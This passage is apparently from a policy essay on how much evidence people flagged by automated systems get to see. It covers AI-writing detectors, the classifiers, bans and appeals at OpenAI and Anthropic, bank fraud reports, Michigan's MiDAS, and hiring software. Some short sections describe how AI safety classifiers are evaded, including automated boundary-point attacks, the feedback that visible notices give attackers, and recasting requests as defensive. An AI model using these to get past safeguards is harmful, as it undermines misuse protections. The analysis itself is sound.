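Turnitin also worries about evasion. It won't name the paraphrasing tools its detector recognises, because students would then use others. That is a good reason to withhold the list, which would help cheats choose a tool and rarely help an innocent student. It is a weaker reason to withhold a report on an essay the student has already submitted.

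Some teachers want students to see their scores earlier. In *AI Detection Report*, a post on Turnitin's forum, a lecturer complained that students came to check their AI score each time they submitted work, and asked for a student view so that students could make changes. Faculty have also asked Turnitin for a setting that shows students their scores. Showing the scores would save the lecturer time, but students who used AI could revise until the score fell, and honest students would do what Ostovitz does.

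Another argument against hearing every student properly is that it takes too long. A Melbourne tutor told Farrago that the university pays for 30 minutes per essay, whereas a thorough check for AI takes about two hours. But a conversation about a flag can be quick. John Grady, who teaches at a high school near Cleveland, runs every essay through GPTZero and checks the revision history of any that scores over 50%. If the student made few edits in little time, he asks them to explain the flag. He estimates that about three-quarters of those who did use AI admit it, and he lets them rewrite the work for less credit.

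Grady's approach lets an honest student reply before losing a mark, without showing anyone live scores. A university could do the same by showing scores only to staff while students are writing, then attaching the full report, any comparison texts and the marker's own reasons to every allegation.

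## AI companies that flag their own users

An AI company that flags a customer already holds the conversation, so it could show the person the message at issue more easily than a university can show a student proof of cheating. Anthropic and OpenAI usually tell people something when a classifier stops a single request. When the companies close an account, many users report learning little more than that it was closed. At the University of Melbourne, by contrast, students see more of the evidence as a case becomes more serious.

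### What users learn at each stage

The table sorts the companies' notices by level of disclosure, from nothing to access to the monitor. The entries for bans and appeals also draw on what users report.

| Stage | Anthropic | OpenAI | Level of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked request | A notice, sometimes naming the policy area | "This content can't be shown", or an error code | Notice, sometimes the rule |
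| Switch to a weaker model | A notice at each switch | A notice, and the model's name in the request logs | Notice |
| Action on a whole account | That an organisation is on hold for "unusual activity" | That a request needs additional safety checks | Notice |
| Warning | That the user's prompts seem to break the usage policy | That activity may conflict with its policies | Notice, sometimes the rule |
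| Ban | An appeal form, and a general list of grounds for bans | An email with the reason, which users say can be just "cyber abuse" | The rule at most |
| Appeal | Whether the ban stands | Whether the ban stands | Notice |

Neither company describes giving users the score, threshold or error rate behind a flag at any stage. Users come closest to learning what was flagged when a request fails, because they have just sent it. Even then, the notice doesn't identify the passage, which may be in a file the model read.

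OpenAI runs extra automated checks on some cybersecurity and biology requests to its GPT-5.6 models. The user sees a message that the request needs additional safety checks, and can either wait or retry with a faster, less capable model. Either the current request or a run of recent ones can trigger the checks. If recent requests triggered them, OpenAI may temporarily check every request from the account, including those unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. Users can't tell from the message whether the current request or earlier ones triggered the checks. An older wording, "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk", was more informative because it named the subject and showed that the problem lay in the user's history.

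The checks stop once a user's recent activity no longer meets OpenAI's safety criteria, which the company doesn't spell out. New risky activity extends the checks, and clicking the thumbs-down button sends feedback but doesn't lift them. Users whose legitimate requests keep failing can write to support with the exact message, the time and the request's ID number, so they have to help the company find evidence it already holds.

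OpenAI tells people how to rewrite a permitted request that its systems blocked. It suggests asking for a defensive result, such as fixing a security hole, and leaving out exploit details that the task doesn't need. The first suggestion could help attackers evade detection, because they can easily claim a defensive purpose. The second is safer, because an attacker who follows it gives up part of what they wanted.

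OpenAI also switched some users to a weaker model earlier in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers sent suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the older GPT-5.2. At first, only the newest test version of its command-line tool displayed a notice, and OpenAI said it would add the notice to its other products within days. Until then, users of those products could find out only by checking which model had answered. OpenAI had announced the practice publicly, whereas Anthropic deliberately hid some of Claude Fable 5's safeguards that June.

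### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. In its launch post, it said classifiers would pass requests on three subjects to the weaker Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). It promised to tell users each time this happened. A fourth safeguard appeared only in the system card, a safety document that is 319 pages long according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

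The fourth safeguard covered requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing the chips they run on. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay from the day after the launch, quotes the passage. Fable 5 would still answer such requests itself, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or retraining a small part of it. Anthropic published this policy, but users would see no sign when it was applied to them.

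Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The rate inside those organisations could still have been high. Anthropic would have weakened about 30% of the answers they received if they sent 0.1% of all requests, or about 3% if they sent 1%.

The system card gave two reasons for the restriction itself. Anthropic did not want to speed up other developers who might build equally risky models with weaker safeguards. It also expected some firms to ignore its terms, which already banned using Claude to develop competing models. A spokesperson later told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Anthropic also wanted to protect the American lead in advanced chips and the software that runs on them.

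Critics objected to the restriction and, separately, to the secrecy. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* argues that researchers could not report a wrong flag they didn't know about, so Anthropic would lose the complaints that had helped it improve earlier classifiers. Anthropic could also widen the safeguard without outsiders noticing. The essay's author had talked to friends in AI safety research, whose work often resembles frontier development. Almost none could tell whether the safeguard would affect them, and they hesitated to use the model. The secrecy therefore harmed people whom the safeguard might never have affected, because any poor answer could have been deliberate.

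The same essay makes a case for hiding the flag from the user. Automated attacks on a classifier send many versions of a request and keep the ones that get through. The UK AI Security Institute had recently published such an attack, called boundary-point jailbreaking, which found prompts that defeated Anthropic's classifiers across the board. A visible notice shows the attacker whether each attempt worked, while a somewhat worse answer gives a much weaker signal.

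The essay doesn't explain why, given that argument, Anthropic didn't also hide its safeguards on cyberattacks and biological weapons, where misuse would do more harm. One likely reason is that hidden safeguards can harm innocent users. If a hospital asks a model to check its software for weaknesses and unknowingly gets a deliberately poor check, it may put the software into use. If the model openly refused, the hospital would look for help elsewhere.

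Two readers of the essay also disagreed, without offering a test, about whether a company could hide that it had weakened a model's answers. One argued that a well-funded Chinese developer would study the pattern of answers for a few hours and then treat weakened ones as refusals. The other doubted this, because someone who has never seen the model's full ability has nothing to compare the weak answers with.

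Within two days of the launch, Anthropic promised to make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation to developers. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. The company could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and so release the model quickly "with very few false positives". It called this choice "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and told users that they should know what safeguards exist and why.

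As in the earlier example of strategic classification, a monitor designed to resist evasion also flags more honest people, in this case because it has to block harmless requests that resemble prohibited ones. If flags are visible, honest users therefore receive more of them, but they can see the flags they receive.

Whether a hidden or a visible classifier is worse depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that, in every million requests, a hidden classifier wrongly weakens 30 answers and a visible one wrongly redirects 1,200. The visible classifier makes 40 times as many mistakes, so if each one wastes three minutes of a user's time, the hidden classifier is worse overall only if its mistakes waste more than two hours each on average. A researcher could easily lose more than that by building on an answer that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. These numbers are invented,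 and Anthropic did not publish the real ones when it changed course. It based its apology on what users should be able to see, and did not report that anyone had got past the hidden classifier.

### False positives after the change

Once Fable 5 began visibly passing these requests to Opus 4.8, users learned that a safeguard had been triggered and what kind it was, but they still could not see the flagged passage or the score.

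A reader commented under the essay, citing a post from Anthropic's developer account, that visibility had brought a much higher rate of false positives, which the company hoped to lower. The reader had already been switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 while checking doubtful mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. Opus 4.8's work was good enough that the reader would not have noticed the switch without the notice. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that users can't rely on the quality of the answers to detect a wrong flag.

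Anthropic had little time to study the visible version. On June 12, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's visible cybersecurity safeguards, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users until July 1. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new cybersecurity classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but wrongly flags more users doing routine coding and debugging.

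Anthropic later made its biology safeguards less restrictive. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company knowingly launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August it rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, with advice from internal and outside experts, and retrained it. In the company's tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%.

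If the mix of requests stayed the same, that figure implies that roughly 85 of every 100 earlier biology flags were on requests that Anthropic was now willing to let Fable 5 answer, such as questions about lab results or symptoms. Unless the new classifier misses a lot, at most about 15 were on requests the company still wanted to block, and those included legitimate professional research that could also help an attacker. Anthropic could have shared this estimate with users who saw the notice in July without revealing anything about how to get past the classifier.

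### Warnings, bans and appeals

Anthropic warns users when it believes their prompts break its usage policy. It warns businesses that build on its models based on how much prohibited activity it finds across the whole account, so a firm may get a warning because of a few of its customers. People can dispute a warning by email and a ban through a form. A member of an organisation that Anthropic has put on hold can click a button to request a review. The published grounds for a ban are repeated violations of the usage policy, signing up from an unsupported location, and breaches of the terms of service.

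OpenAI tells users to check its notification for the reason and the next steps. It has separate appeal routes for warnings, temporary suspensions and closures. It asks people appealing a warning or closure to describe the relevant activity and explain why the decision was a mistake, which is reasonable if they know which activity the company means.

In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer with the username sergeykomlev describes receiving a cyber abuse warning from OpenAI about a day after finishing a tool, built with Codex, that let a service's own users and administrators export account records. The developer explained the whole project in an appeal, but OpenAI upheld the warning without identifying the prompt, the policy section or the behaviour to avoid in future. The developer had to guess whether login code, exports or data migration had caused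 the flag. An OpenAI employee called the developer's suggestion that the company explain more "useful feedback" but gave no date for acting on it.

Both companies can also ban people for reasons unrelated to what they asked a model to do. Sina's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on a wave of closures in November, lists accounts that shared payment cards or devices, resold access or came from bulk sign-ups among the hardest hit. A score from a misuse classifier would not explain the ban to such a person. The useful evidence would be the shared card or the link to another account, and the company might have to withhold some of it to protect someone else's privacy.

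Anthropic treats only certain features of Claude.ai as covered by the EU's Digital Services Act, so a person banned over an ordinary chat can't count on receiving the statement of reasons that the Act requires.

### Complaints about unexplained bans

Many people have complained on OpenAI's forum about bans they could not understand. In *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions*, cucumberEl describes losing an account on June 25 after more than three years as a paying subscriber. cucumberEl reports receiving no evidence or specific reason, and only automated replies to appeals. In *What is the logic behind the account suspension?*, a user who denies any risky activity says the email gave "cyber abuse" as the reason. In *Account Deactivated* (2026), a subscriber who had built more than 30 customised versions of ChatGPT reports losing them all on July 9.

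More complaints followed in November. One forum user said that OpenAI had rejected a first appeal within minutes and a second, detailed one in about a minute, according to *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026). Another said OpenAI had closed their account over a link to a previously banned one, but the user denied having any other account. OpenAI's support staff said they could not handle appeals in public and pointed people to the appeal form. They gave no reason for the bans. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) treated the reports as unverified. Sina also mentions complaints about Anthropic, including one case where it closed more than 60 paid accounts at once.

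We can't tell from these posts how many bans were wrong, because guilty users also protest, satisfied users have nothing to post, and privacy prevents OpenAI from giving its side in public. But some were mistakes. In *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, a customer doing security work reports that OpenAI apologized for having "incorrectly deactivated" the account and restored it, but without the paid subscription.

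Withholding the reason for a ban matters most when a company's classifiers block something its staff say is allowed. In the autumn, people used AI models to reverse engineer the software on devices they owned, for example to remove advertising from televisions. Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, reports that OpenAI cited "cyber abuse" when it banned a user who had done this with Samsung televisions, and that others received warnings or restrictions. Tarun Gogineni, an engineer at OpenAI, then wrote that the blocks were "mostly accidental" and that OpenAI had no rule against reverse engineering with Codex. A user told only that the ban was for "cyber abuse" could not be sure that this statement applied to their case. If they had known that the television project was the cause, they could have quoted Gogineni in an appeal.

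OpenAI has also admitted suspending many people at once by mistake. On its public status page, it attributed the suspensions to "an issue" and described the work of restoring accounts, subscriptions and credits. IsDown's copy of the record, *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), dates the incident to June 5 and lists its duration as about 17 hours. An OpenAI employee later gave the date as July 5, apparently by mistake. Most of those affected did not need to see evidence, because the company found the fault itself and reversed the suspensions together.

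One user, Madbaron (2026), says in *Banned for no reason, terrible support* that appealing made things worse, because OpenAI restored the accounts of people who waited but not of those who had appealed early and lost. Support staff had written that they could not reopen a final decision, even if the review took place before a broader fix. An employee replied on the forum that OpenAI had banned Madbaron a day before the mass suspension and that specialists had reviewed the case by hand. Whichever account is right, the rule against reopening decisions is a weakness. When a company learns that its monitor was faulty, everyone who lost an appeal while the fault lasted has new evidence, but most of them will never hear about it.

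### What Anthropic's ban figures measure

Anthropic publishes totals for bans and appeals. The table's first column gives the figures published in January (Anthropic, 2026), and the second gives those published in July (Anthropic, 2026). The last three rows are calculated from the first three.

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
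| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned bans as a share of all bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts in the second period. People appealed at almost the same rate, but their appeals were more than three times as likely to succeed. Neither the 10.6% of appeals that succeeded nor the 0.37% of all bans that were overturned measures how many bans were wrong. As with complaints to social media platforms, the success rate among people who appeal can't be applied to those who don't. The 0.37% leaves out wrongful bans that nobody appealed or that a reviewer upheld.

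If every overturned ban was a mistake, the true number depends on two things that Anthropic doesn't publish:

wrongful bans = overturned bans ÷ (share of wrongly banned people who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed)

The published totals are consistent with very different rates of wrongful bans. If 44% of wrongly banned people appeal, the rate in Myers West's survey of social media users, and all of them win, the 42,000 overturned bans imply about 95,000 wrongful ones, or 0.8% of all bans. If only 5% appeal and half of those win, there were 1.68 million wrongful bans, or 15%.

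Other gaps make the figures harder to interpret. The totals cover bans made for any reason, so some reversals may have gone to people who proved that they live in a supported country. They also count accounts, not people, and one person may have opened thousands of accounts automatically. Anthropic has warned of slow replies, so some appeals from June were probably still waiting for an answer when the period ended, and some of the bans it overturned in January dated from the previous year.

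The rise in successful appeals could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more people, reviewed appeals more generously, or corrected one large batch of errors. Better notices could also have helped innocent people write stronger appeals. The totals don't show which of these happened.

Anthropic could measure its error rate by having reviewers examine a random sample of bans, whether or not anyone appealed. If they found 40 mistakes among 1,000 bans, the true error rate would probably be between 3% and 5%. If Anthropic published a separate rate for each reason it bans people, a person banned for misuse could see how often such bans are wrong, and the figures would not reveal how to evade the classifier.

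### Verified access instead of an explanation

Both companies also let some flagged users regain access by proving who they are. Anthropic readmitted Helton, the security researcher whose Claude Code session it had blocked in April, through its Cyber Verification Program. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in that field access to Claude models whose safeguards permit more biology. OpenAI's equivalent for security work is Trusted Access for Cyber. When OpenAI rerouted requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, affected customers could regain access to the model by verifying their identity, and companies could apply on behalf of a whole team.

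OpenAI has since made approval more specific. It now grants a basic level, Daybreak Blue, to a particular person or service for a particular project, model and product, and requires separate approval for its specialist models. Its other safeguards still apply to approved users.

Verification suits cases where a request could be legitimate or harmful but the user's role can be confirmed. A contract or an employer's confirmation would establish that a hired security tester's work was authorized, while showing the tester the classifier's score would not. Verification also reveals nothing about the company's classifier.

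Take the earlier AI company with ten million users, whose classifier flags 800 of its 1,000 offenders and about 100,000 innocent people. Suppose 60% of those innocent people are security workers who get verified, and 2% of the flagged offenders get verified by fraud. The company then flags 784 offenders and about 40,000 innocent people. Verification cuts wrong flags by 60%, but a person who is still flagged has a 98% chance of being innocent.

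Those 40,000 people have little use for verification. They include developers writing ordinary export tools, students asking about biology and readers checking the mathematics in a paper. None of them does security work, so they have no professional status to prove, and they would have to hand over identity documents to get past a classifier's mistake. OpenAI acknowledged in *Cyber Safety* that Trusted Access would not suit everyone, and planned to move most checks from whole accounts to single requests. Knowing which request caused the flag would help these users more than proving their identity.

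Verification also doesn't stop a company from closing the account. At least two people who complained about the June bans in *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives* said they already had OpenAI's approval for security work. The one whose account OpenAI restored had been doing the same work for weeks or months before the ban and had asked for someone to review the case.

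Some users respond by leaving. Koebler reports that people who reverse-engineer their own devices are moving to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. OpenAI and Anthropic will not be able to see or flag what those users do with these models.

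## Fraud detection and hiring: opposite rules on telling people

AI companies mostly decide for themselves how much to tell a user they ban. Banks and employers in the United States have less choice. A bank that reports a customer to the authorities must keep the report secret from the customer. But an employer that plans to reject an applicant because of a background report must first give the applicant a copy.

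### What banks must keep secret

An American bank has to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) when a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank has reason to suspect, for example, that the money comes from crime. The regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, normally gives the bank 30 days to file after it detects the facts. The bank must not disclose the report or anything that would reveal its existence, even in response to a subpoena.

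FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026) gives three reasons for the ban. Disclosure could alert suspects, discourage banks from reporting, and put the people who file reports in danger. The law firm Morrison Foerster adds, in *Regulators Clarify*, that a suspect who learns of a report may destroy evidence, move money or flee. Only some of these worries are about people gaming the bank's software. A launderer who learns of a report can move money without knowing how the software works.

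The ban covers the report but not "the underlying facts, transactions, and documents". FinCEN and four banking regulators issued the statement in September 2026 because banks had asked what they could tell customers. A bank can say that it is closing an account over suspected fraud. It can also discuss the dates, amounts and parties of a transaction and ask where the money came from, even if a well-informed customer would guess that a report exists. For example, if a customer received $9,000 from a stranger after selling a car, the bank can identify the payment and look at the bill of sale.

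The statement permits such conversations but doesn't require them. It also doesn't mention the scores that banks' monitoring software produces, so a bank can't be sure whether a score counts as an underlying fact. An earlier notice from FinCEN put the civil penalty for revealing a report at up to $100,000 per violation, on top of possible criminal penalties. Because explaining too much could break the law, a bank clerk takes less risk by explaining nothing and angering the customer.

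### The UK's new rules on closing accounts

The UK now requires payment providers to give some explanation when they end a customer's contract. For open-ended contracts made on or after April 28, 2026, providers must give 90 days' notice instead of two months', with reasons "sufficiently detailed and specific" for the customer to understand the decision, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025). The notice must also tell customers that they can complain to the firm and to the Financial Ombudsman Service, according to Vixio. The rules cover online payment firms as well as banks, according to DLA Piper's *Terminating payment services* (2025). Customers with earlier contracts keep the old terms.

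The exceptions matter most to someone whom fraud software has wrongly flagged. A firm can close an account faster if it reasonably suspects a link to serious crime, and it doesn't have to give a reason if doing so would be unlawful. Under British law, bank staff commit a crime if they reveal that a report has been made to the authorities and this is likely to harm an investigation. A customer who loses an account because the bank no longer wants small businesses will therefore get a full explanation, but one mistaken for a money launderer may get none, because the exception depends on the same suspicion that customer needs to dispute.

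### Michigan's automated fraud findings

When a report to the police is kept secret, it is still up to the police to check the suspicion before anyone is punished. In Michigan, by contrast, the same software raised the suspicion and decided most of the cases, and people were punished on the basis of its decisions. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the software, called MiDAS, to look for benefit fraud in October 2013, and let it decide cases until August 2015.

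MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with records from employers and other agencies, going back six years. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described the process as the accused claimants alleged it. One of the system's methods spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter. If someone earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and truthfully reported no income afterwards, they would appear to have earned $500 in every week, including the weeks they claimed benefits for, and the software would treat this as fraud.

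The agency sent the accused a questionnaire through an online account. It asked whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits, but didn't tell them what it suspected. The suggested answers included "I needed the money". If people chose certain answers or did not reply within ten days, the software found them guilty. Many had stopped using the account years earlier and never saw the questions. The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of four times the amount, so a person who had received $3,000 owed $15,000 before interest.

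*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the results of the state's later review of cases that nobody had appealed.

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings of fraud reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both together | 62,784 | About 70% |

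The Sixth Circuit cites an earlier review in which the state's auditor found no fraud in 93% of more than 22,000 cases. The court called these false positives, but 93% is the share of fraud findings that were wrong, not the false positive rate, which would have been much lower.

Unlike the success rates that social media platforms and AI companies publish, the figures in the table cover people who did not appeal. Appeals had settled only 4,955 of Michigan's fraud cases, about 7%, and most of the unchallenged findings turned out to be wrong. An operator therefore can't treat a lack of appeals as a sign that its flags are right, especially if it hasn't told people what it flagged them for.

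In most of the reversed cases, though, the person had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to defraud anyone. MiDAS had often found a real discrepancy but wrongly classified it as fraud. Wage records can't show what a person intended, and the agency tried to find out only through the questionnaire. Findings that an investigator had also handled were wrong about half as often as those made by software alone, though the agency may have sent investigators different kinds of cases.

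### What the courts held about MiDAS

In 2019 the Sixth Circuit allowed the claimants' due process claim to go ahead. They alleged that the state had ended people's benefits and seized their tax refunds without notice or a hearing, and the court held that any reasonable official would have known that doing so was unlawful.

The evidence turned out to be less favourable to the four plaintiffs who remained by the same court's 2023 opinion, FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. The agency had sent each plaintiff notices naming the employer and the period concerned. None had lost ongoing benefits, and the state took their money only months or years later. The trial judge thought the questionnaires were too vague, and that the later notices explained the accusation well enough but came after the decision. The appeals court did not decide whether the forms violated the Constitution. It held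 that no earlier case had clearly forbidden them, which was enough to protect the two officials still being sued.

Claimants did better in the state's own courts. Grant Bauserman was told in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June. It declared its decision "null and void" only in September 2015, after reviewing the information he had sent, and then began to put things right. He lost his money even though he had answered the accusation, because the agency did not have to read his answer first. Teddy Broe did not know he had been accused, because the agency had written to an online account he no longer used. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the majority ruled that such people could sue the state for damages.

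The state agreed to a $20 million settlement, which has received final approval (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). The agency says computer errors led it to wrongly accuse about 40,000 people (Michigan Public, *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement*, 2023), but the settlement covers only those who had to pay, or lost a tax refund, without a chance to give their side.

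### A secret risk model in the Netherlands

The Dutch government defended secrecy more openly. Its system SyRI linked records about tax, work, housing, benefits and much else to find people who might be committing fraud. The software gave points for each warning sign, and more for unlikely ones. If the total reached a cut-off, analysts checked the case and could send a risk report to the agencies involved. The government could keep the report for two years. The law did not require anyone to tell the person, although people who asked could consult the register.

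The state refused to reveal the warning signs or the model, even to the judges, because citizens could then change their behaviour. This concern was reasonable for some of the signs. One published example was having several lock-up garages in the same neighbourhood, and a fraudster who knew that could rent the next garage in a friend's name.

But the secrecy also weakened the state's case. The government told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree, and the judges said they could not check this. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) held that the law violated the right to private life. The court accepted that benefit fraud was serious enough to justify linking people's records, but objected that people could hardly defend themselves against a risk report and that no outsider could tell whether the model linked fraud to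 poverty or an immigrant background. The government had used SyRI only in what it considered problem districts, which made the second objection more serious.

In the ruling, the judges wanted either insight into the warning signs and the model, or other legal safeguards to make up for the lack of it, so governments don't have to publish every fraud model. The Dun & Bradstreet case later brought a similar approach to European data-protection law, letting a court or regulator examine what a company wants to keep secret.

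### What an American employer has to hand over

More than 95% of American employers check applicants' backgrounds before hiring, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law. What Employers Must Know* (2026). Many buy reports from companies that collect criminal records, job histories and similar information. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, best known for its rules on credit reports, also covers these, and gives applicants rights at each stage:

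1. Before ordering a report, the employer tells the applicant in a separate document and gets written permission.
2. Before rejecting the applicant even partly because of the report, the employer provides a copy of it and a summary of the applicant's rights.
3. After the rejection, the employer names the company that supplied the report and explains that the applicant can get a free copy and dispute mistakes.
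4. If the applicant disputes something, the reporting company investigates free of charge, usually within 30 days, and corrects or deletes whatever is wrong or can't be verified.

The second step gives the applicant the evidence while the employer can still change its mind. The fourth puts the burden of proof on the accuser, because any item that nobody can confirm must be removed. Under the same rule, a university would have to drop any AI-detection flag that it could not support with other evidence.

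The Act doesn't specify how long an employer must wait between showing the report and rejecting the applicant. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission have suggested five business days, but investigating a dispute can take 30 days, and the employer doesn't have to hold the job open. An applicant whose report lists the conviction of someone with the same name may be rejected before the error is corrected, though the correction could still help with later applications.

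### The suit against Eightfold AI

In January 2026 two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, which sells software that ranks candidates. According to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026), they say the company collects information about applicants from sources such as social media profiles. They also say it gives applicants no chance to correct that information. The software allegedly rates each person's "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5 (*AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*). According to the complaint, as summarised in Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), it also labels people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before any human looks at the application.

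Kistler told the New York Times, "they're not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issue" (quoted in LegalReader's *Job-Seekers Sue Eightfold AI for “Gatekeeping” Resumes*, 2026). The applicants argue that Eightfold should have treated them as the Act requires, and they don't need to show that the scores are biased or wrong to make that case.

To win, the plaintiffs have to show that the software meets definitions written in 1970. The Act covers information about a person's character, reputation or personal characteristics that an employer uses to decide whom to hire, which could easily include a score of 2 out of 5. But it applies only if the information comes from a "consumer reporting agency", a business that regularly collects or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. The company says it only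 makes software, which employers build into their own systems to analyse information that applicants provide, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026).

Much therefore depends on where the data comes from. If the software evaluates only Kistler's application, it looks like a tool for reading applications faster. If it adds facts that Eightfold gathered elsewhere, it looks much more like a background report. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which helps enforce the Act, advised in 2024 that the law could cover scores like these, but withdrew the advice in 2025. By late April 2026, the case had moved from a California state court to a federal one, and no judge had ruled on the question.

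A victory would not settle what applicants could see. When people ask a reporting company for their file, the Act lets the company leave out credit scores and other "risk scores or predictors". Employers must provide a copy of the report before a rejection, with no such exception, so applicants would probably have to get the score from the employer. They could then correct a wrong job title or a missing degree, but it is harder to see how anyone would investigate a claim that a person is an introvert.

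### State and city laws on automated hiring

Some states and cities have rules specifically for hiring software. Most require employers to tell applicants that the software is being used, but not to share the applicants' results.

| Law | What applicants learn beforehand | What they can learn afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, enforced since 2023 | That a scoring tool is in use and which qualifications it assesses | What type of data it collects and from where, but not their score |
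| Illinois, video interviews, since 2020 | That AI may analyse the video, and how it works in general | Nothing about the result |
| Illinois, hiring generally, since January 2026 | That the employer uses AI | Nothing about the result |
| California privacy rules, from January 2027 | That software will make the decision, and how | On request, how it processed their data and what came out |

New York City also requires a yearly independent bias audit, and the employer must publish a summary. An audit doesn't help a person whose score is based on someone else's record. California's new right is more useful to that person, but it applies only where software replaces or nearly replaces human judgement, and businesses can withhold trade secrets and details that would weaken their defences against fraud.

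Colorado's 2024 AI act, as first passed, went further. It required employers to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, a chance to correct their data and, where feasible, an appeal to a human. Lawmakers postponed it in 2025, before any employer had to comply.

Applicants can also sue for discrimination. In June 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss claims under California's employment law in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about another company's screening software (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). The judge found it sufficient that Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools in California. A lawsuit may eventually reveal how software scored people, but few applicants can wait that long to learn why an employer rejected them.

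### Applicants flagged for using AI

Employers now worry that candidates use chatbots to answer test questions or feed them lines during video interviews. Companies that supply remote tests look for signs such as pasted answers, window switching, or eyes that move as if reading, and report them to the employer. American employers generally don't have to explain a rejection, so an applicant whom the software wrongly flags may get only a standard email. A wrongly flagged student at least learns of the accusation. We don't know how many employers tell applicants more than they have to.

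The laws in the table don't clearly help flagged candidates. New York's law covers tools that score candidates to assist a hiring decision, and an employer could argue that a cheating flag checks whether the candidate took the test honestly, not their ability, so the law doesn't cover it. In Illinois, a general notice that the employer uses AI would not tell candidates that the software had flagged them.

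The Fair Credit Reporting Act has a different gap, since it excludes reports that contain only information about the reporting company's own dealings with the person. In *Hodge v. Texaco* (1992), a federal appeals court applied this exclusion to a laboratory's drug test. A testing company that records a candidate's screen and reports what it saw could argue that the exclusion covers its reports too. That argument gets weaker if the company compares the answers with other people's tests or looks up the candidate elsewhere, because the report then contains more than the company's own observations.

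American law treats polygraphs differently from software that flags job applicants for cheating. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from giving applicants lie detector tests. Where it does allow a polygraph, the employer can't act on the result until it has interviewed the person about it and handed over the examiner's conclusions, the questions and the charts. Congress wrote the law for polygraphs and similar devices, so it probably doesn't cover software that looks for pasted text or watches applicants through a webcam. Applicants flagged by such software probably have no similar right to see the evidence. Europeans have a better chance of seeing it, since they can ask for a copy of their personal data.

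### Why the rules differ

A customer who learns of a bank's report could ruin the investigation it starts, whereas an applicant can't do much to a criminal record by reading it. This explains part of the difference, but protecting an investigation usually justifies delaying disclosure more than never disclosing. The Fair Credit Reporting Act makes an exception when an employer hires outside investigators to look into staff misconduct. The employer can act on their report without showing it to the employee first, but must give the employee a summary afterwards. The polygraph law is stricter and requires an employer investigating a theft to tell the employee in writing, before the test, why it suspects them.

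It also matters who is being checked. Money launderers use many accounts at several banks and can compare which payments went through, whereas ordinary applicants apply one at a time and have no reason to work out how background checks work. Hiring does attract some organised fraud. American prosecutors have charged people who helped North Korean workers get remote jobs under stolen identities, and an employer who suspects this has good reason to contact the police before contacting the applicant.

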